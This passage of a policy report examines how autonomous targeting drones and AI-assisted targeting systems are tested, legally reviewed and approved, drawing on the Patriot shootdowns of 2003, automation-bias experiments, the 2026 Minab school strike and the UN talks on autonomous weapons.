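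Testers could also describe the military situation and ask a panel of experienced officers and lawyers to label each case. The test would then measure how often the software agrees with the panel. Suppose that each member sides with the majority in 80% of cases, independently of the others. Two members would then agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so software that agreed with any one of them 68% of the time would be doing as well as a colleague. That would not show whether either was right. A panel is more useful for extreme cases. Software that recommends killing 50 civilians to destroy a parked lorry should fail, but rejecting that attack does not show that the software can judge the tank case correctly.

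The commander would do better to make the judgement in advance and give the drone a simpler rule, such as "do not attack if anyone is within 50 metres of the vehicle". Testers can score how well the drone follows this rule. If the software overlooks one bystander in five, the drone will break the rule in about a fifth of the cases where one person is standing near a tank it would otherwise attack. The drawback is that the rule cannot respond to events, so the drone would spare the tank that was about to fire on the bridge unless the commander had foreseen that case.

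### Attempts to measure ethical performance

In the late 2000s the roboticist Ronald Arkin, at Georgia Tech, designed an "ethical governor", software that checked a simulated drone's proposed attacks against coded rules. To assess proportionality, it compared the expected damage with the target's military importance. People still had to decide how important the target was, which is the hardest part of the judgement.

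DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) is developing benchmarks for how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to deal with it. The programme does not build weapons. In December 2024 the agency announced contracts for this work with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, the software company CoVar and the University of New South Wales. CoVar planned to represent each situation, together with the commander's intent, as a graph of linked facts from which software could calculate the difficulty.

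Measuring difficulty would be an improvement. A drone that makes the right choice in 98% of scenarios on an empty plain may do very badly in a market town, and a single score doesn't show the difference. But people have to decide what counts as difficult and which choice is right, and their disagreements will affect the benchmarks. Developers could also train their systems on the published scenarios, which would raise the scores more than it improved the systems. The programme also took its framework from the Pentagon's responsible-AI policy, whose future is uncertain, so the benchmarks may fall out of use if the policy is dropped.

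ASIMOV's scores could help a lawyer see which situations a test plan had missed, but the lawyer could not use them to judge whether a particular attack would be lawful, since that depends on facts that exist only on the day of the attack.

### Reviews throughout a system's life

Article 36 was written for weapons that change little after purchase. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the UN experts' draft of December 2025, proposed legal reviews before deployment and, where applicable, throughout a system's life. Under the draft, states should also review any modification that significantly affects how the system identifies, selects and engages targets, or the results they expect from it. The draft uses "should" and makes any exchange of review practices between states voluntary. The experts changed parts of the text before adopting their report in September.

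Nobody can tell whether retraining has significantly changed the drone's recognition software without testing it, so the tests have to come before the decision about whether to hold a review. Engineers should compare each update with the version that the lawyers last reviewed, because small changes can add up. Suppose the army requires a new review whenever an update raises the error rate by 25%, and each of ten updates raises it by 10%. If engineers compared each update only with the one before it, none would trigger a review. Yet the error rate would have grown from one mistake per 1,000 harmless vehicles to about 2.6, and an identification would have at least a 95% chance of being correct only where there were no more than 18 harmless vehicles per armoured one, down from 47.

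If every update needs a six-week review and updates arrive monthly, lawyers fall further behind with each one, and crews may have to use software with a known fault in combat while the corrected version awaits approval. Lawyers could instead approve a range of updates in advance. An update for use over dry open country might need no new legal opinion if fresh tests put its error rate below 1.3 per 1,000, which would take about 2,300 trials without an error, and if it did no worse with buses and ambulances than the reviewed version. Lawyers would review any other update.

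Incidents should also reopen a review. The GGE on LAWS draft would require states to investigate incidents that may involve violations of the law, but it does not connect those investigations to the legal review. If a drone running unchanged software attacked a farmer, nothing in the draft would expressly require lawyers to revisit their original opinion.

### Whether the law should set numbers

Under the protocol, a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt, and a similar presumption covers objects that civilians normally use, such as houses and schools. Neither rule specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption, and the experts' December draft contains no percentages either.

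The practical case for numbers is strong. They would give testers the thresholds that Boothby thinks they may need. The software already contains one, since the drone attacks when its score passes some value. If lawyers don't choose the figure, an engineer will, perhaps without realising that the choice has legal consequences. A published figure would also stop two reviewers from reaching opposite conclusions about the same results.

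Critics can reply that an error rate measures the wrong thing, because it describes a class of identifications, while doubt concerns the particular object being targeted. If the operator sees a child's face at the window, it is irrelevant that 95% of the drone's identifications are correct. A force might also use a permitted error rate to excuse mistaken attacks. With a threshold of 95%, it could carry out 2,000 attacks, hit 100 wrong targets and report that it had met the standard.

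A single error rate can also hide the worst mistakes. Suppose a drone with the flaw in Trumbull's example misidentifies one school bus in ten but only one in 10,000 other harmless vehicles. If one harmless vehicle in 1,000 is a school bus, the drone's overall error rate is about 0.2 per 1,000, so it would easily pass a limit of one per 1,000.

These objections count against treating a number as permission to attack. They are weaker against using numbers to set minimum standards that a weapon must meet before it is issued, with separate limits for each kind of terrain and for buses, ambulances and other objects whose loss would be especially grave. Commanders would receive only drones that met every standard, and would still have to decide on each attack. An operator with any specific reason for doubt would have to stop the attack.

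### The UN talks

States have argued for more than a decade about whether to settle such questions in a treaty. The experts adopted their September report by consensus after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The following week, at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found the report weaker than the discussions behind it, but a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

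Russia told the same meeting that existing law applies in full, that nobody had made a convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. It added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. China asked for a next step that everyone could accept. At the review conference in November, the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument". *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on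 actual rules.

The ICRC accepts that existing law restricts these weapons but says it leaves some questions unresolved. Together with the UN, it has called for a ban on two kinds of autonomous weapon rather than all of them, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026): those whose effects the operator cannot predict, and those that deliberately target people. The drone would probably fall outside the ban on targeting people because it looks for vehicles. Whether it is predictable depends on where it flies, since its error rates are known over dry open country but not over snow. A ban on unpredictable weapons would therefore be hard to apply without evidence of a system's operating envelope.

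The ICRC has the stronger argument on whether existing law is sufficient. Russia is right that the law already applies, but Article 36 does not settle which updates need a new review or whether target-ranking software needs one at all. A treaty might not settle these points either. The December draft would have helped with updates, though only as a recommendation. The September definition has made the status of networked software less certain.

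Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on a Monday. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can do this. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the drafting from a pro-treaty standpoint. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal had been weakened to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

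The experts will report in 2028 on an instrument that may or may not be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this outcome a significant achievement, but conceded that people could see it less favourably. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them outside this convention. Earlier campaigns against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions both left the convention when it stalled, and produced treaties banning those weapons in 1997 and 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined either treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could contain much stricter rules on testing and review, but it would probably not bind the countries with the most weapons to test.

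## How operators rely on machines in practice

People who review or approve a weapon often count on an operator to catch its mistakes. Testing the machine alone cannot show whether the operator will catch them.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In an error of commission, the operator acts on a wrong output, for example by letting a drone attack a tractor. In an error of omission, the operator misses something, such as tanks hidden under nets, because the machine gave no alert. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified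 the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### How much a human check adds

Suppose a system gets 5% of its outputs wrong and an operator checks them all. If the operator catches 80% of the errors, wrong outputs that get through make up 1% of the total. If the operator catches only 20%, they make up 4%, which is hardly better than no check. An operator can also reject correct outputs, as the third row shows:

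| Operator's performance on 1,000 outputs | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of errors, rejects nothing correct | 10 | 0 |
| Catches 20% of errors, rejects nothing correct | 40 | 0 |
| Catches 80% of errors, rejects 20% of correct outputs | 10 | 190 |

The operator's catch rate also depends on which errors the machine makes. Suppose 40 of the 50 errors are obvious, such as a barn, and ten are difficult, such as a bus in haze. If the operator catches 38 of the obvious errors and two of the difficult ones, the overall catch rate is 80%. If engineers then fix all the obvious errors, the machine's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, but the number of errors that get past the operator falls only from ten to eight. An army that still assumed an 80% catch rate would expect only two errors to get past.

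Better machines may also make operators less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the drone assesses 50 harmless vehicles a day and misidentifies one in 1,000, its operator will wait 20 days on average to see a mistake, and may then have only a few seconds to recognise it.

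### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist. The Army took the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many friendly aircraft, and when it entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode. The guidance changed after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. In 1992, Hawley warned the Army about relying on it, without success.

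In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight at them. The crew sent the aircraft an electronic identification query and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing both airmen aboard.

The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises, found many contributory factors:

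- **The software's criteria were too broad.** They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the threat from Iraq, and the Tornado's descent matched them.
- **The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.** They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.
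- **The crew had little other information.** Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they had not loaded the codes for one of the identification signals that all coalition aircraft used.
- **The Tornado's own identification system had a fault.** The likeliest cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the Tornado's faulty equipment. Its investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", followed the rules and not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew believed what the Army had trained them to believe, so it is misleading to treat the shootdown as one crew's lapse. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if procedures call for more trust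 in a system than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies higher up.

After the Tornado, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that they could leave the system in automatic mode and still take a second look before Patriot fired. On 2 April, Patriot displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". The officer meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile there, the interceptor's seeker found an American F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

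Central Command's summary gives a different cause. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported its finding that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile, and that their matching reports made them "increasingly confident". NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the summary also found soldiers had broken the procedures for obtaining launch status. Errors in two batteries of the same type are not independent. If each battery displayed a false missile once in 1,000 tracks, independently, both would do so on the same track once in a million. If the second repeated half of the first one's mistakes, both would do so once in 2,000.

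The Defense Science Board (2005) still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and probably destroyed every one. But it also mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft. That was one shootdown per 20,500 of the coalition's 41,000 sorties, but 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements. The Army had expected heavy missile attacks, which would have left little time for human decisions, according to Brookings, a think tank. The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic protocol, displays and software were poorly suited to conditions with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. It recommended more operator oversight and control.

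Clark and McLemore wrote that the shootdowns ended because Patriot was switched to a mode in which operators ordered each shot. This is weak evidence for human control because, by Hawley's account, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, after the second shootdown. Patriot fired no more missiles in that war. No more ballistic missiles arrived either, so the new arrangement's ability to stop them was never tested.

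### Experiments on accepting advice

To measure how people use advice from AI, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Russia and China. The final version appeared in a journal in 2024. The experiment went like this:

1. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones and practised five times, with feedback.
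2. In each of ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.
3. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which the researchers described either as extensively tested or as still in testing. Chance determined whether the advice was correct.
4. They could then keep their answer or change it. In the remaining rounds they received no advice and their first answer stood.

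When advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI can be overconfident in it, while those who know more understand its limits.

Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than tossing a coin, so many had good reason to take advice. Among those with little confidence in their own ability, people with little background in AI used its advice correctly about 50% of the time, and people with a lot did so nearly 70% of the time. This does not prove that teaching people about AI would help, because the researchers measured participants' background rather than assigning it.

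Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets changed their answer to match it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. These changes occurred in 3.9% and 9.0%, respectively, of all easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong.

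The cadets may have resisted wrong advice even better than this suggests. Wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right, and the cadets were right more often, scoring 77% during practice compared with 52% for the public. If they and the public were right as often in the main test, wrong advice misled the cadets in about 11% of the cases where it could have, and the public in about 35%.

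Cadets and the public showed similar levels of algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of these rounds and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate the problem. The cadets' figure amounts to 229 of their 516 rounds, but about 275 of those rounds must have included correct advice, so cadets would have rejected it more than 80% of the time. Cadets scored 77% in practice, so they would usually have given the correct answer already, and the count seems to include those who kept it.

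The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while that description made little difference to the public. This is encouraging, but the experiment did not vary the cadets' training, so it cannot show that training made the difference. Timing may also have mattered, because the public took the test three years before the cadets, when people knew less about AI. Nobody in either group was tired, under fire or responsible for a real aircraft.

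### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran campaign

The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, relied on AI on a much greater scale. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used the Maven Smart System, and Claude through it, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on Maven that gives a rate of 5,000 targets in a day.

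If one team had checked all of the first 1,000 targets, it would have had 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour per target, or less than six minutes at 5,000 targets a day. Staff may also have vetted many targets long before the war. The published pace therefore does not show whether the checks were careful. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many people checked the targets, what information they had and how many targets they rejected.

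Officials have described the human role only in general terms. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his forces used advanced AI tools to help pick targets and that humans approved the strikes, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Senior officials quoted in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

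Speeding up targeting can also remove people who might have noticed a mistake. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 an American corps using Maven needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. Some of those staff probably did clerical work that is no longer needed, but others were looking at the targets.

Maven's general accuracy is a poor guide to what happened in Iran. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. The software may have changed since then. The figures also measure how well it recognises objects in images, and a system can recognise a building correctly without identifying who uses it.

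### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT.

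The evidence that the United States was responsible is strong. The Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack using video, interviews and other records, and reported that at least one American missile struck the school. In March, a U.S. official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the Pentagon's initial inquiry also appeared to point to the American military.

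The Pentagon has said much less in public. It opened a formal investigation in March (Michigan Public, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026). By June it had not officially admitted harming civilians, but had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base, according to Airwars. Central Command received the investigators' findings in April, but an official told CNN that it needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, advisers to Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told staff that the report would not be released until after the November elections at the earliest, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in Crust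 News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

Accounts of the cause therefore come mostly from unnamed officials, who largely agree that outdated intelligence was involved. CNN reported that a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as a military site, although it had been a school since at least 2016, according to Particle News. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school.

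Accounts differ on the role of AI in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a newsletter article hostile to the administration, reports that officials involved in the unreleased review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with old satellite images and staff cuts. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from outdated information. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed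 a human had made the final decision, according to the EconoTimes article. It also reported that a UN mission had found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and that the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, leaving the role of AI unresolved.

These accounts could all be partly right. If people left an old entry in a database, Maven could have recommended the site because of that entry, and an officer could have approved the recommendation after checking it against the same entry. The officer would have had the authority to refuse but no reason to. Semafor makes a similar point about reviewers who did not compare old satellite images with recent ones, which showed new walls and a separate entrance.

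Another allegation points to the opposite of automation bias. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", people had ignored repeated warnings from the Pentagon's own targeting platform to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If so, the software's warnings were sound and people neglected them. An army that responded only by telling officers to trust computers less could make this failure more likely.

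According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The AI checks could help if they compare targets with sources outside the military databases, such as public maps, and if someone has time to act on the warnings. At 1,000 targets a day, flagging 5% would mean 50 investigations a day.

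### Remedies and the evidence for them

Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias, but evidence about which remedies work is still limited.

The cadets paid attention to how well tested their adviser was. Their caution was sensible, but it could not make them more accurate, because the researchers had randomised the description separately from the advice, so it gave no clue to whether the advice was correct. If a drone's screen showed 95% over ploughed land, where only 47% of its identifications are correct, the operators who paid most attention to the number could be the most misled. A display that shows operators how uncertain a machine is should use error rates from tests in similar conditions, and indicate when no such tests exist.

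Explanations can also increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or very demanding, according to a review cited by Kahn and colleagues. The review found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically and verify an output independently. The drone could prompt its operator to identify a vehicle before showing its own answer. Participants in both aircraft experiments had to answer before seeing the advice, but no group saw the advice first, so the experiments can't show whether this order helped.

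The case for training operators on system failures rests more on reasoning than on evidence. The British inquiry criticised Patriot training for neglecting false alarms, and the Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley found that the same sorts of mistake still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Training had not become substantially longer, and crews still moved on before they became truly proficient. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest another danger, that a one-day introduction to AI might take people from too little trust to too much.

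Training also cannot make people watch a screen attentively for days. An American general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An army could add occasional simulated mistakes to an operator's routine work so that real ones were less of a surprise, but it would have to ensure that the operator never dismissed a real target as a drill.

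The Patriot crew would probably have spared the Tornado if they had taken more time, but the delay could have killed them if the missile had been real. Unless people inside a building are about to launch an attack, a commander loses little by waiting for a new photograph, because the building will usually still be there tomorrow. The drone's operator might gain half a minute by having it circle once more, at the risk of losing a moving target.

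The case for independent sources is stronger, because the people involved in all three disasters lacked or did not use them. A link to headquarters might have helped operators identify the Tornado. A different kind of sensor might have exposed the false missile in April 2003, and a recent photograph might have shown the school. As LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025) puts it, oversight "can't catch what it can't see". The source has to be independent in fact, because a second officer reading the same database adds very little.

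These measures are worth little unless the army tests operators and machines together. Testers could show operators 1,000 of the machine's outputs, with mistakes hidden among them at the usual rate of 5%. If half the outputs were wrong, operators would be unusually suspicious, and the test would overstate how many mistakes they normally catch. Suppose they catch 40 of the 50 mistakes. The 95% range for their true catch rate is then about 66% to 90%, so between 0.5% and 1.7% of all outputs would be mistakes that operators miss. Testers should also count the correct outputs that operators reject, and repeat the test at the end of a night shift, with the radio busy.

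### Human judgment and human control

Neither the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" nor the British phrase "meaningful human control" has a settled meaning. People can exercise judgment before an attack and then have no further influence over it, whereas control suggests that they can still affect what happens, or have at least set limits tight enough to make the result predictable.

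| | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Understand where the drone works, know what is in the square, and be free to refuse or restrict the attack | The same, and set limits on area, time and target that keep the drone's effects predictable |
| During the attack | Perhaps nothing, if the earlier judgment still holds | See what the drone is about to attack, recognise a mistake and stop it in time |
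| If the enemy jams the link | Rely on the judgment made before launch | Rely on the limits, which must be tight enough to replace supervision |
| When approving a target that software recommends | Have enough information to assess the recommendation | The same, with enough time and authority to reject or change it |

The draft American law approved by a Senate committee in June would bring the two closer, because it defines judgment partly as the ability to supervise a system and intervene.

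Either phrase can become a formality. Hawley describes an older American requirement for "positive human control" over automated air defences, which nobody ever clearly defined. Developers and users said they met it even when that meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had both judgment and control on paper, because they could have held their fire, but they lacked both the information and the training to use them well.

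A stricter test would measure whether an operator can stop an attack in the time available. Suppose the drone gives ten seconds' warning before it attacks. The video takes one second to arrive, the operator needs five to recognise a school bus and one to press the button, and the command takes another second to reach the drone. The operator can stop the attack with two seconds to spare. In haze, recognising the bus takes nine seconds, so the command arrives two seconds too late and the operator has no control over the attack, even though the button still works.

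## Approval to field a system, and keeping that approval valid

A drone whose operator can stop a mistaken attack in clear air but not in haze may be acceptable for some uses and not for others. Someone has to decide which uses to approve and sign for that decision. Testers, engineers and lawyers supply the evidence, but the decision also depends on how badly the army needs the drone and how much risk it will accept. An approval covers a particular system for particular uses, based on the evidence available that day, and the system, its uses or the evidence can change within a week.

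### The American senior review

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 version requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. Two of those officials and a different third must approve it before fielding.

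| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine let them exercise it |
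| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

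The first review mostly examines designs and plans, while the second requires results. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, no matter how the department bought it, so an army cannot avoid the second review by describing the drones it sends to the front as prototypes.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, though they still need testing, legal review and the ordinary approvals for buying weapons:

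- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed vehicles, ships or occupied bases from sudden or massed attacks by engaging objects such as missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that engage objects to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some kinds of jamming.

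The drone needs the senior review even if its commander plans to supervise every flight, because it hunts vehicles instead of defending something. It would be exempt if the army bought it with only the first mode, in which the operator approves each attack. A later update that let it attack without the operator's approval would require the review.

The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense when a missile is seconds away, but it does not mean these weapons are safe. A Patriot battery guarding a base in automatic mode appears to qualify, and Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

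The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and the directive sets no time limit on a waiver. A legislative provision catalogued by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, requires the secretary of defense to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason for it and how long it should last. This notice would at least make it harder for an emergency exception to become permanent unnoticed.

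### The British scheme

Under the British Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, project teams rate the ethical risk of an AI system, and a higher rating requires approval from someone more senior. Responsible AI Senior Officers oversee how their parts of the ministry apply the rules.

The British scheme covers more systems than the American review. The agent that plans the drone's searches is not a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 does not apply to it, even if its orders lead to many attacks. JSP 936 covers it because it is AI. But the American test is easier to apply, since officials can usually tell from the design whether a weapon selects its own targets. Rating ethical risk takes more judgment, and a team that wants quick approval has a reason to rate its own system low. Someone outside the project should therefore check the rating before it determines who approves the system.

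In March 2026 the ministry also opened an AI Model Arena, where it can compare models. The results can help a team choose a model, but small differences could easily be due to chance, such as when one model identifies 92% of 500 test pictures correctly and another 90% of a different 500. The chosen model would still need tests in the drone, with the drone's camera and crew, before anyone could approve it for use.

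### What should reopen an approval

Under the American directive, a modified weapon needs a new senior review, before development and again before fielding, if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. For the drone, changes in these could mean retraining its software, guarding a road instead of searching a square, operating in winter, targeting lorries, or facing a new kind of netting.

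The directive doesn't define "substantially", so whether an update still fits the original approval depends on how precisely officials wrote it. Almost any update would fit an approval for "a drone for attacking armoured vehicles". If they instead approved version 4.2 over dry open country, with no more than 1.3 mistakes per 1,000 harmless vehicles, a project team can check whether an update still meets each condition.

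Read literally, the directive also has a gap, because it requires a new senior review only for modified versions of a weapon. Suppose the enemy starts bolting dummy gun barrels onto lorries. The drone's earlier test results may no longer be a good guide to its performance, but no new review would be required because the drone itself has not changed. The directive does require the armed services to watch for changes in the operating environment and decide whether more testing is necessary, but a new test does not oblige the three officials to reconsider their approval. A better rule would require them to do so whenever the assumptions behind the approval stop being true, whether the drone or the enemy has changed.

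Suppliers can also change a system without telling the people who use it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can make a material change to an AI system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement is particularly useful for language models, because a supplier may run them on its own computers and update them at any time.

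Gradual changes in the data are the hardest to notice because each day looks much like the one before. The army could look for them by flying the drone in "search only" mode behind its own lines, where soldiers can check what each vehicle is. Over 100 searches with 20 harmless vehicles each, a drone that misidentifies one in 1,000 should make about two mistakes. The army might decide to reopen the approval if the drone made six or more. An unchanged drone would make that many by chance in fewer than 2% of such checks. If the true error rate had tripled, the army would detect the change in only about 55% of checks, but it would almost certainly detect a tenfold increase. These checks can catch a serious deterioration fairly quickly, but may take months to confirm a modest one.

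### The drone after a software update

Suppose the engineers release version 4.3, retrained on pictures of tractors in ploughed fields. The army wants to install it everywhere and to let the drone attack over ploughed land for the first time, but these are separate decisions.

For dry open country, the testers can start by running both versions on the recorded pictures of 50,000 harmless vehicles. Version 4.2 made 50 mistakes. Version 4.3 corrects 30 of them but makes 25 new ones, for a total of 45, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The 25 new mistakes matter more, because the drone would now attack vehicles that it used to leave alone. If 15 of them are ambulances, the army should reject the update, even though the total fell. If they show no pattern, and the new version finds as many armoured vehicles as before, the update probably stays within the original approval. The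 testers would still need some real flights to check whether the new software runs more slowly on the drone's processor, which they can't learn from recorded pictures.

Ploughed land is a new operating environment, so attacks there would need a new senior review. The testers show version 4.3 2,000 tractors on ploughed fields, and it misidentifies four, or two per 1,000, compared with 200 per 1,000 for the old version. But because this estimate rests on only four mistakes, its 95% upper bound is about 4.6 per 1,000. At that rate, if most of the other vehicles in the fields are tractors, the drone can meet the army's 95% threshold for an attack only where there are at most ten harmless vehicles for each armoured one. The example's farmland has 20, so despite the hundredfold improvement, the drone should only search there and report what it finds.

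The army should also keep version 4.2 ready to reinstall. Otherwise, if someone discovers a serious fault in version 4.3 during a battle, the commander will have to choose between a faulty drone and no drone.

The directive's rules on retesting would apply too. Changes made after the first operational tests must be tested enough to show that they have not weakened critical safety features. If an update adds a new operating state, such as a way of flying after losing satellite navigation, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, can order separate tests of that state. It may also require a new test of the whole system if an update changes how the drone moves from one state to another. Testing the whole system is sensible because a drone that searches and attacks correctly might still switch from one to the other at the wrong moment.

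### Incidents and near misses

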